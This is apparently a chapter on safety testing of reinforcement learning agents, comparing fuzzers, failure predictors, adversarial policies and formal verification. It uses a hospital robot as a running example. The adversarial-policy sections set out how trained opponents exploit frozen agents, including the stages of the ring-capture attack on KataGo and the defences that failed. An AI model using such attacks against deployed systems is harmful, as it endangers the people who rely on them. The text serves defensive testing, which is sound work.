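$$n(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \lVert b(x) - b_i \rVert ,$$

where $b(x)$ is its descriptor and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are the three nearest descriptors on record.

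A search for diverse policies can miss the best-performing ones. *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (Templier, Grillotti and colleagues, 2024) compared MAP-Elites with an evolution strategy, which searches only for a higher return, on a simulated walker. MAP-Elites spread its trials evenly over the grid and found good gaits of many kinds. The evolution strategy spent most of its trials on a few kinds of gait and found one that was faster than any from MAP-Elites.

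Finding failures can take relatively few tests. Mazouni and colleagues ran 5,000 tests per method, with ten repetitions, on a walker, a lunar lander and a taxi in a grid of streets. MAP-Elites found 30% more failures than random testing on the walker, about three times as many on the lander and 12% more on the taxi. Novelty search found 56% more than random testing on the walker but 23% fewer on the taxi, and its results varied widely between repetitions.

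The descriptor affects both the number and the apparent variety of failures. For the lander, it recorded where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. By this measure, MAP-Elites found 189% more kinds of failure than random testing, but the final states of its failed landings were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. An engineer could reasonably count these landings as many failures or as one.

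The walker experiments used four pairs of features as descriptors. Depending on the pair, novelty search found from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites varied less, finding between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing. MAP-Elites is therefore the safer choice for a tester who has to choose a descriptor before seeing any results.

Quality-diversity search can also reveal unusual successes, because it sorts every trajectory by behaviour, whether or not the agent failed. However, if a tester keeps only the trajectory with the lowest return in each cell, a failure will replace any unusual success in the same cell. A search for new strategies should therefore store both successes and failures in each cell.

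### Six methods compared

Most developers of these tools chose their own tasks, settings and competing tools, and often left out random testing. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers and random testing under the same conditions. They ran each method for 12 hours on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times. They tested the three agents from their random tests, which control the Mountain Car, a two-legged walker and a car in the CARLA traffic simulator. The fuzzers could vary the starting position in Mountain Car, 15 features of the walker's terrain, and 63 settings in CARLA, including the weather and the other vehicles.

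Besides MDPFuzz, the fuzzers were:

- CureFuzz, which favours configurations that a neural network finds hard to predict, as a sign of novelty
- G-Model, which trains a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, to propose configurations
- SeqDivFuzz, which stops an episode early if it resembles previous ones
- QDFuzz, which uses quality-diversity search

The table gives the average number of unique crashes and, in brackets, the number of tests each method completed.

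| Method | Mountain Car | Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (626,885) | 8,026 (444,764) | 157 (2,377) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (446,376) | 11,945 (359,301) | 291 (1,909) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (86,480) | 1,000 (87,379) | 140 (2,217) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (247,001) | 1,050 (100,906) | 188 (2,380) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (86,868) | 97 (7,413) | 77 (2,067) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (453,012) | 7,330 (131,919) | 195 (2,175) |

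MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment. Random testing came second in two of them, mainly because it spends no time deciding what to test. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz found only 2% more crashes than random testing. In CARLA, where each test takes far longer, it found nearly twice as many, but its count varied between runs by more than half its average, so five runs give only a rough estimate of the advantage.

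A fixed time limit favours methods that run tests quickly when crashes are counted in total. QDFuzz had the highest crash rate per test on the walker, at 5.6%, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. These rates matter more than the totals for teams that test a physical robot or use a slow simulator.

Kang and colleagues also grouped the crashes into clusters, once by configuration and once by the agent's trajectory. Each cell below gives the average number of configuration clusters, then the average number of behaviour clusters.

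| Method | Mountain Car | Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

The ranking changes completely in CARLA. MDPFuzz found 291 crashes in only 2.0 behaviour clusters, while random testing found 157 in 6.2 and G-Model found 188 in 10.4. Varied configurations did not guarantee varied failures either. On the walker, SeqDivFuzz covered 8.0 configuration clusters but only 2.0 behaviour clusters, while QDFuzz covered 2.0 and 16.4 respectively.

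### What the counts measure

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting configuration or the trajectory differs. They argue that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, such as misjudging the distance or reacting slowly. That can happen, but they also count the same mistake again whenever the starting position shifts by a millimetre. The 11,945 crashes that MDPFuzz found on the walker formed only 13 behaviour clusters, so an engineer would have fewer than 11,945 faults to repair.

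Kang and colleagues' cluster counts can't show whether failures are all of one kind, because their clustering method, like the score in the StarCraft study, never gives fewer than two clusters. MDPFuzz's crashes in CARLA might therefore have been of a single kind. The method comes from *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) and adds clusters only when the silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the clusters are, rises by at least 20%. On Mountain Car, every testing method scored the minimum for behaviour, so those scores can't be used to compare the methods.

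In CARLA, the definition of a crash covered both collisions and trips that the car did not complete within 200 steps. A car that waits too long at a junction and one that hits a cyclist would each add one to the total, although they would count very differently in a safety case.

Some configurations are impossible for any agent, such as one that starts with a stationary car a metre ahead. To exclude them, Kang and colleagues ran a second, independently trained policy in each configuration and counted a crash only if that policy succeeded. This is sensible because a success proves that the task was possible, but the check also removes hard configurations in which both policies fail for avoidable reasons. In CARLA, the second policy failed in 2.5% of random tests. If two hospital robot policies both hit patients on crutches, for example, the check would exclude those collisions. The check also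 doesn't show whether a configuration ever occurs in practice.

The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting configurations. Kang and colleagues conclude that each method explores a different region, and recommend combining them. This is probably good advice, but the low overlap is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks. Where settings vary continuously, two methods could expose the same fault thousands of times without using exactly the same starting point.

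Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes have a lot in common. They trained a classifier to recognise the last 25 steps before the walker fell, using crashes from one method, then tested it on crashes from another. Its accuracy was at least 93% for every pair of methods, compared with about 70% for always predicting "no crash". This doesn't prove a common cause, though, since most falls may look alike just before the walker hits the ground.

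### Retraining on the failures

Developers can use a list of failures to retrain the agent. Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on the crashes each fuzzer had found, then ran that fuzzer again for 12 hours. QDFuzz found 1,414 crashes instead of 2,418, a drop of 41.5%. MDPFuzz found 19.5% fewer, and CureFuzz found as many as before. The QDFuzz result should be treated with caution because QDFuzz had averaged 7,330 crashes on the same agent in the main comparison, and Kang and colleagues do not explain why the starting figure here was lower.

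The same retrained agent did no better on 1,000 random configurations. It failed in 19 of them, compared with 16 before retraining, and 15 of the 19 failures were new. Retraining therefore fixed about 12 failures and introduced 15. The difference between 16 and 19 is too small to show that the agent got worse, but a tester who only repeated the QDFuzz search would have reported a large improvement.

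Other fuzzers also exposed new weaknesses in retrained agents. After the agent was retrained on crashes found by QDFuzz, MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes than it had before the retraining. After the agent was retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 47.8% more. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, and only retraining on those reduced the number found by all six methods, by between 2% and 79.5%. A developer who repairs an agent this way should test it afterwards with random tests and with a search method not used in the repair.

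### Agents that rarely fail

The agents in that comparison failed in at least 1% of random tests, far more often than a hospital would accept. Lin and colleagues tested agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random episodes and measured how many tests each method needed to find one failure.

They also proposed Prior Random Testing, which doesn't use the return. It places each new test in the largest gap left by earlier ones. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint, 0.55, is 0.25 from both tests, but 0 is 0.3 from the nearest, so the next test will probably be close to 0. The method therefore tends to try extreme values early, and these are often the hardest. If the tester expects the hard cases elsewhere, they can use a simple formula to move the early tests there.

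The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

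On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, every method that Lin and colleagues compared with their own was slower at finding failures than random testing. Cart Pole, in which a cart must balance a pole, illustrates why. Every successful episode earns exactly 500, so the return doesn't indicate whether a failure is near, and a search guided by it wastes tests on small variations of safe configurations. In Mountain Car, low returns surround the failures, and MDPFuzz used them to find a failure in 96 tests on average. The table understates the number of episodes that MDPFuzz and CureFuzz needed, because it leaves out 2,000 preparatory episodes for each.

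Prior Random Testing depends on someone knowing what makes a task hard. Lin and colleagues expected the worst starting point in Mountain Car to be the bottom of the valley, but the failures came from starting points partway up the slope, and their method needed more than four times as many tests as MDPFuzz. For the hospital robot, most engineers would test crowds and fast walkers first. A robot that fails only in an empty corridor with a polished floor would pass these early tests, and the method would then depend on spreading its tests evenly.

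### Learning from the training log

A surrogate model can screen configurations without running the simulator. INDAGO, by Biagiola and Tonella, trains a small neural network to predict failures from the configuration and result of each episode in the agent's training log. A genetic algorithm or hill climbing then alters configurations in which the agent failed during training until the network predicts a high chance of failure. The tester runs only the resulting configurations in the simulator. The method builds on the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues, but constructs new configurations rather than ranking random ones.

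INDAGO-Nexus, which Bartlett and colleagues developed, also rewards each proposal for differing from earlier ones. On a parking task, it found a median of 7 clusters of failures, compared with 5 for INDAGO, but only 10 failures in total, compared with 14.5. With a self-driving car, it found 5.5 clusters, compared with 3 for INDAGO. On a humanoid, each found one cluster. INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than INDAGO across the three tasks.

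INDAGO's network goes straight from a configuration to a prediction and ignores what happened during the episode. DreamTest, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, describe, uses the recorded steps as well. It trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will do next, how the surroundings will respond and whether the episode will end. Given a new configuration, it generates $K$ imagined episodes and computes the score

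$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} e_{k,t}\, f_{k,t} ,$$

where $e_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that imagined episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $f_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance that such an ending is a failure. With ten models, scoring a configuration takes about 10 milliseconds, while a simulator run can take tens of seconds.

Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures that were not already in the training log. The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 failures in parking, 21.5 with a humanoid and 12.2 with a small self-driving car. The best rivals found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the humanoid difference could be due to chance. MDPFuzz, which did best over 12 hours in the study by Kang and colleagues, averaged fewer than one failure in parking and fewer than one with the car. MDPFuzz had no training log to learn from and little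 chance to build up a useful pool in 50 runs. A hospital that buys a finished robot may also lack the training log.

Excluding known failures made a large difference. In one search with the car, DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures per run, of which 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new if any setting differs after rounding to four decimal places, which is a low bar, so they also sorted the failures by behaviour, using every number of clusters from 2 to 40. DreamTest covered the most clusters in most cases. With the car, however, several competing methods covered more clusters than DreamTest when the total was small and fewer when it was large, so a study that reported results for only one number of clusters could have favoured either.

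They also found that the labels in the log become outdated, because each one records whether the agent failed at that point in its training, and the finished agent may behave differently. When they reran 4,547 of the parking configurations with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became passes, more than half of the recorded failures in that set, and 20 recorded passes became failures. For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures.

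Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each configuration had only one new run. But testing a surrogate against the old labels partly measures how well it predicts an agent that no longer exists. The new failures matter more for safety, because a tester who reruns only the recorded failures would miss the 406 humanoid configurations in which the agent had succeeded before but fell in the new run.

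### What a list of failures proves

Each confirmed entry on the list proves that the policy can fail in that configuration, at least in the simulator. The hospital robot could have a thousand collisions on its list and still be within the limit of one collision in 10,000 deliveries, if those configurations are rare enough.

As in any guided search, the share of tests that end in a crash is not the failure rate. Importance sampling could correct for the difference if the tester knew how likely the search was to try each configuration, but a fuzzer that repeatedly alters its earlier choices does not normally provide those probabilities.

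A search that finds no failures does not prove that the agent is safe. Zolfagharian concedes that no testing method can guarantee finding every safety violation, and therefore pairs STARLA with monitoring of the agent in use. The Mountain Car agent that Lin and colleagues tested had failed 56 times in 100,000 random episodes, so another random series of that length would almost certainly contain a failure. G-Model ran 20 searches of up to 100,000 tests each on the same agent, and 19 of them found no failures. G-Model's training had not converged, and it kept generating configurations at the edges of the permitted range, while the failures lay near the middle.

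## Opponents trained to defeat an agent

A fuzzer usually chooses a configuration before the episode starts and then lets the episode run. A child who wants to make the hospital robot brake can instead watch the robot and react to every turn it takes. Testers can reproduce this kind of opponent by training a second agent, called an adversarial policy, to make the first one fail.

### Freezing the agent under test

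The tester first freezes the policy of the agent under test, known as the victim. The victim's actions then follow fixed probabilities, just as the simulator's physics does, so the tester can treat the victim as part of the environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, express this as

$$s' \sim T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one, $a_\alpha$ the opponent's action, $a_v$ the victim's action, $\pi_v$ the victim's frozen policy and $T$ the simulator's rule for what happens next. The opponent receives a reward when the victim loses, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. It has to play against the victim many times but does not need to know the victim's weights.

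Developers of game programs commonly use self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself and both sides improve. A copy tends to share the agent's blind spots, so it may never try the moves that would expose them. An adversarial policy instead only has to beat one victim, which cannot adapt, and it may be useless against other opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method closer to fuzzing that runs a quality-diversity search over game settings without training an opponent.

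Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to defeat simulated humanoids that had learned football penalties, wrestling and a blocking game through self-play. In the blocking game, a runner must get past an opponent to a finish line. A normal opponent won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial opponent won 86% after less than 3% as much training as the runner. The adversarial opponent never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of episodes, so the opponent had been winning by affecting what the runner observed. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of episodes in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

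### The attack on KataGo

Those humanoids were clumsy, so a more capable agent might not have such a weakness. To find out, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. It gets stronger with more search steps per move, and the researchers estimate that it plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 steps.

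The opponent used the same kind of search, except that on KataGo's turns it took the reply from KataGo's own network. The opponent learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the opponent's win rate passed a threshold, at first 50%, the researchers replaced KataGo with a stronger version. Once they reached the strongest version, they increased the search used by that version in stages to 131,072 steps per move.

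The first successful opponent exploited a detail of the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in use, stones left on the board count even if they are doomed. KataGo passed while a few of the opponent's doomed stones still kept its territory from counting, and lost. The opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its human-style features, which is evidence against some observers' suspicion that it was following human etiquette. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version, and the researchers trained a new opponent.

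The new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimate went into training KataGo.

### How the encirclement works

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A connected group of stones is captured when the other side fills every empty point next to it. The opponent wins in four stages:

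1. It places a small group of stones that looks certain to die.
2. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The opponent gradually builds a second ring around KataGo's.
4. It fills the last empty points beside KataGo's ring and captures the whole ring at once.

In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The opponent started the inner group at move 20 and the outer encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

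The same opponent won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played before. These win rates are low, but the opponent's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of the program it was playing, and even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People adapted the opponent's strategy better than the opponent did. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. Other players have since used encirclements against several leading programs.

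### Why ratings missed the weakness

Go ratings place all players on a single scale. Under the widely used Elo system, the probability that player A beats player B is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. By this measure the opponent would be far above KataGo, which is itself far above the best humans. Yet when Wang and colleagues let the public play the opponent online, it ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. The novice beats the opponent, the opponent beats KataGo and KataGo beats the novice, so no set of ratings can describe all three results.

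A rating summarises an agent's results against the opponents it has played, and few of them had any reason to build rings. In the discussion below *Beyond the Board*, a post on later experiments, KataGo's developer explains that such rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals trained with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Simple hand-written opponents that played at random, filled the edges or mirrored KataGo's moves did not expose it either, and had little success once KataGo used four or more search steps.

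### Attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new opponents against the defended program.

The first defence, which KataGo's developer had already introduced in December 2022, was to start a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from hand-picked positions containing rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo used. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble following a long ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

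| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new opponent | Opponent's training computation, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

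The first two defences worked well against the opponents they were built to stop but failed against new opponents, most of which used other kinds of ring. A human would find these variants no harder to handle than the original.

The 91% in the first row came from a different trick. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently because it evaluated the position as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prohibited this. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same whichever version of the rule was in force, and suggests that the rule matters too rarely for the network to learn this exception.

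The defences did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine rounds also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version beat the defended one in 66% of games at 4,096 steps. The transformer result is weaker evidence that attacks take little compute, because the program had little training and its opponent started from the one that had beaten KataGo. It does show that the flaw is not limited to convolutional networks.

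Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two types. In 720 games started from positions where a ring had already formed, the original opponent beat their conventional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. However, they did not train a new opponent against the mixed network, the test that every defence in Tseng's study failed.

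In July 2026 KataGo released its first official version to support transformer networks, which are stronger than its earlier networks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the current networks still have the weakness.

### Testers that control the surroundings

Outside games, the second agent can control whatever disturbs the system under test, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or other road users. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains bystander agents, which are neither opponents nor partners of the victim, to disrupt its task. As in Go, victims retrained to resist the bystanders failed again when the bystanders were retrained and their number changed.

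A tester with complete control over the surroundings can cause a collision in uninteresting ways, for example by having a person sprint into the hospital robot. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to aircraft collision-avoidance systems, therefore looks for the most likely failure. At each timestep the tester chooses a disturbance $x_t$ and receives the reward $\log d(x_t \mid s_t)$, where $d$ is the ordinary probability of that disturbance in state $s_t$. Over an episode without discounting, these rewards add up to

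$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log d(x_t \mid s_t) = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t \mid s_t),$$

the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. An episode that ends without a failure incurs a penalty, which is usually larger the further the system was from failing. With a large enough penalty, the tester earns most by causing a failure through the least unusual sequence of events.

Suppose a person near the hospital robot lunges sideways with probability 0.005 per timestep and stops abruptly with probability 0.015. One collision requires three lunges, which have a combined probability of about one in eight million and a total reward of about −15.9. Another requires two abrupt stops, which have a probability of about one in 4,400 and a reward of −8.4. The tester will learn to cause the second because its reward is higher. The penalty for a harmless episode also limits which collisions the tester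 will report. If that penalty is 10 and ordinary walking barely reduces the reward, the tester will score higher by leaving the robot alone than by arranging the three lunges, so it will never report that collision.

The robot's failure probability may be higher than the probability of the most likely collision sequence, because many other sequences may also end in a collision. The result also depends on the model of how people move. If the engineers give running a probability of zero, the tester will never find a collision with someone who runs.

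### Limits on a simulated worker

In the factory study, Huck and colleagues had a learning agent control the worker, and they set limits on the worker's movements instead of assigning them probabilities. The worker could walk at up to 1.5 metres per second and turn at up to 90 degrees per second. Within those limits, walking straight ahead and weaving around the robot counted as equally acceptable. The robot had a conventional controller, but the testing method would be the same for a learned policy.

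The researchers compared the trained worker with one that moved at random but avoided walls. They tested each combination of three starting situations and three laser-scanner settings three times. When they rewarded the trained worker only for the riskiest moment of each run, it caused more collisions than the random worker in 24 of 27 comparisons.

The trained worker found hardly any more kinds of collision than the random one. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into up to nine types by features such as direction and speed. The trained worker found more types than the random one in four of the nine combinations of start and scanner, fewer in one and the same number in four. The training would have added little to an inventory of hazards, although having more examples of each hazard makes a tester less likely to miss one.

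Limits can also change the kind of failure an opponent finds. Gleave's wrestlers lost as soon as they fell, so the opponent could not lie on the ground and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of episodes, but against two others the kneeling opponent won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less than normal opponents did. If the researchers had tested only wrestling, they would have underestimated how easily an opponent can confuse these agents.

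### Situations that may never arise

A hospital could object that nobody will spend months learning to trip its robot. Whether this objection matters depends on the claim in the safety case.

If the claim concerns average risk, the objection is largely right, because an opponent's win rate, like the success rate of any guided search, does not measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use. But hostile behaviour may be common enough to matter. If someone tries to cause a collision with the hospital robot in one delivery in 5,000 and succeeds half the time, those collisions alone reach the allowed rate of one in 10,000. The frequency of hostile behaviour can also change after the system goes into service, as it did in Go once players had learned the encirclement.

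For a worst-case claim, the rarity of the situation is irrelevant. If $p(\pi, \alpha)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ fails against opponent $\alpha$, any trained opponent $\hat{\alpha}$ gives a lower limit on the worst case:

$$\max_{\alpha}\, p(\pi, \alpha) \ge p(\pi, \hat{\alpha}).$$

An opponent that makes the robot fail can therefore refute a claim that it never fails, but an unsuccessful opponent can't confirm the claim, because any search can miss failures that exist. Some of the opponents in the nine rounds of Go training did poorly against their targets, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to the opponents' training rather than to the defence.

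However, an opponent can sometimes force a failure that isn't the agent's fault. Even a perfect driver can be hit by someone determined to crash, which is partly why Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Tseng and colleagues propose a useful standard, under which a system falls short if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moments, would reliably have done better. KataGo fails this test, since an amateur could have saved its rings. For the hospital robot, the tester could ask whether a porter steering it by remote control would have avoided the collision.

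If a hostile party may be present, the objection fails, and tests against a trained opponent are among the most relevant evidence a tester can get. Freezing the policy keeps earlier test results valid, but it also gives an attacker a target that never changes. The safety claim should state what the attacker can do, including how often the attacker can practise against a copy of the system.

Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring resistance by the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins at a given rate. Experiments can only put an upper bound on this amount, based on the computation a successful attack used, but a hospital would want to know that the amount is at least some safe level. The measure also doesn't account for attackers who learn from someone else's success, as Pelrine did from the records of the opponent's games.

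## Formal verification of learned policies

Formal verification proves properties of a policy for every situation in a stated set, whereas a fuzzer or a trained opponent tests only some of those situations. Some methods analyse only the policy's network and prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden action. Others also model the agent's environment and compute the probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state.

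### Proofs about the network

Suppose the hospital robot must never accelerate when a person is within a metre in front of it. Its distance readings vary continuously, so infinitely many inputs fit this description, and a proof has to cover them all.

Researchers developed many of their methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of an approaching aircraft to recommend a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Engineers computed the value of each action in advance, but the resulting table was too large for aircraft computers, so they trained small neural networks to reproduce it. These networks score each action and choose the one with the highest score, as many reinforcement learning policies do, although they did not learn by trial and error.

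One property to prove might be that the network never recommends a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a solver for such problems. It works roughly as follows:

1. Write every weighted sum in the network as a linear equation.
2. Add the rule for each ReLU, a unit that outputs $\max(0, x)$ when it receives $x$.
3. Add the limits of the region, such as the distances that count as close.
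4. Add the opposite of the property, namely that a left turn has the highest score.
5. Look for numbers that satisfy all these conditions. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that there is none, the property holds throughout the region.

The ReLUs make this difficult. Each one either passes its input on or outputs zero, and once the solver has fixed which case applies to each ReLU, the remaining problem is linear and easy. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, or about $10^{90}$. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex temporarily ignores the rule for some ReLUs, repairs the resulting inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that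 Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks.

### The share of a region that is unsafe

Other verifiers calculate the range of scores that each action can have. Suppose a person is $d$ metres away, with $d$ between 0 and 1, and a very simple policy scores accelerating at $d$ and braking at $d + 0.6$. Braking always scores higher, so the policy always brakes. But accelerating can score from 0 to 1 and braking from 0.6 to 1.6, and because these ranges overlap, they don't prove that the policy always brakes. If the verifier splits the region at $d = 0.5$, accelerating scores at most 0.5 in the lower half and braking at least 0.6. In the upper half, accelerating scores at most 1 and braking at least 1.1. The ranges no longer overlap in either half, which proves that the policy brakes throughout the region.

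Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used repeated splitting to measure how much of a region is unsafe. If $X$ is the region and $X_{\text{bad}}$ the part where the property fails, the violation rate is

$$v = \frac{|X_{\text{bad}}|}{|X|} ,$$

where the bars denote volume. A solver that only answers yes or no would treat a policy that fails in a thousandth of the region the same as one that fails in half of it.

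Corsi and colleagues compared six agents that had all reached the maximum reward on a version of the aircraft task. They checked two properties for each agent: it never turns left when an intruder is close on the left, and it never turns right when an intruder is close on the right. They estimated collisions by comparing each agent's choices with the correct actions in a set of dangerous configurations.

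| Violation rate (approximate) | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.21% |
| 40% | 9.34% |
| 30% | 8.22% |
| 20% | 5.04% |
| 10% | 3.71% |
| 5% | 0.72% |

Agents with the same reward differed about twentyfold in estimated collisions, and ranking them by violation rate gave the correct order. The researchers chose these six from many trained agents to cover a wide range of violation rates, so the ranking might be less reliable among agents that differ less. The collision estimates cover only dangerous configurations, not ordinary flight.

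The violation rate measures the share of the input region where a policy breaks its rule. This can differ from the probability of failure because some inputs occur more often than others, as Corsi and colleagues warned in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020). They later called the rate an upper bound on that probability, which is wrong in general. If the hospital robot breaks its rule in only 1% of the region, that 1% could still account for 30% of its encounters with people.

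The earlier paper also tracked a simulated wheeled robot during training. Once the robot could reliably reach its targets, it began to take shorter paths closer to obstacles. The share of the region in which it obeyed the safety rules fell, but its success rate did not reveal this.

### From single decisions to whole deliveries

A delivery robot that never accelerates near people can still hit someone by failing to brake. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that small errors can also build up over many steps, even if the policy passes a robustness check at each one. To prove something about a whole delivery, engineers need a model of how the robot and its surroundings affect each other.

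A Markov chain is a simple model of this kind. It consists of a set of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the current state. Suppose the hospital robot starts on open floor. From there it reaches its goal with probability 0.9 or comes near a person with probability 0.1. Near a person, it collides with probability 0.02 or returns to open floor with probability 0.98. Let $x_F$ be the probability of an eventual collision from open floor and $x_N$ the same probability from near a person. Then

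$$x_F = 0.1\,x_N , \qquad x_N = 0.02 + 0.98\,x_F .$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$x_F = 0.002 + 0.098\,x_F , \qquad x_F = \frac{0.002}{0.902} \approx 0.0022 .$$

The robot would collide about once in 450 deliveries, a rate 22 times the hospital's limit. To meet the limit without changing how often it comes near people, it would have to collide in at most about one in 1,100 encounters. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM solve the same kind of equations for much larger chains.

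The calculation is exact, but its inputs are usually estimates. If the 0.02 came from two collisions in 100 encounters, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.24% and 7%. The collision probability per delivery could then be from about one in 3,700 to one in 130.

A chain gives the same result as counting if the tester estimates all four probabilities from the same set of complete deliveries, because $x_F$ then equals the share of those deliveries that ended in a collision. The chain saves work when the tester can study its parts separately. Each delivery in the example averages about 0.11 encounters, so a tester would need about 90,000 deliveries to observe 10,000 encounters, but could stage 10,000 encounters directly in a simulator.

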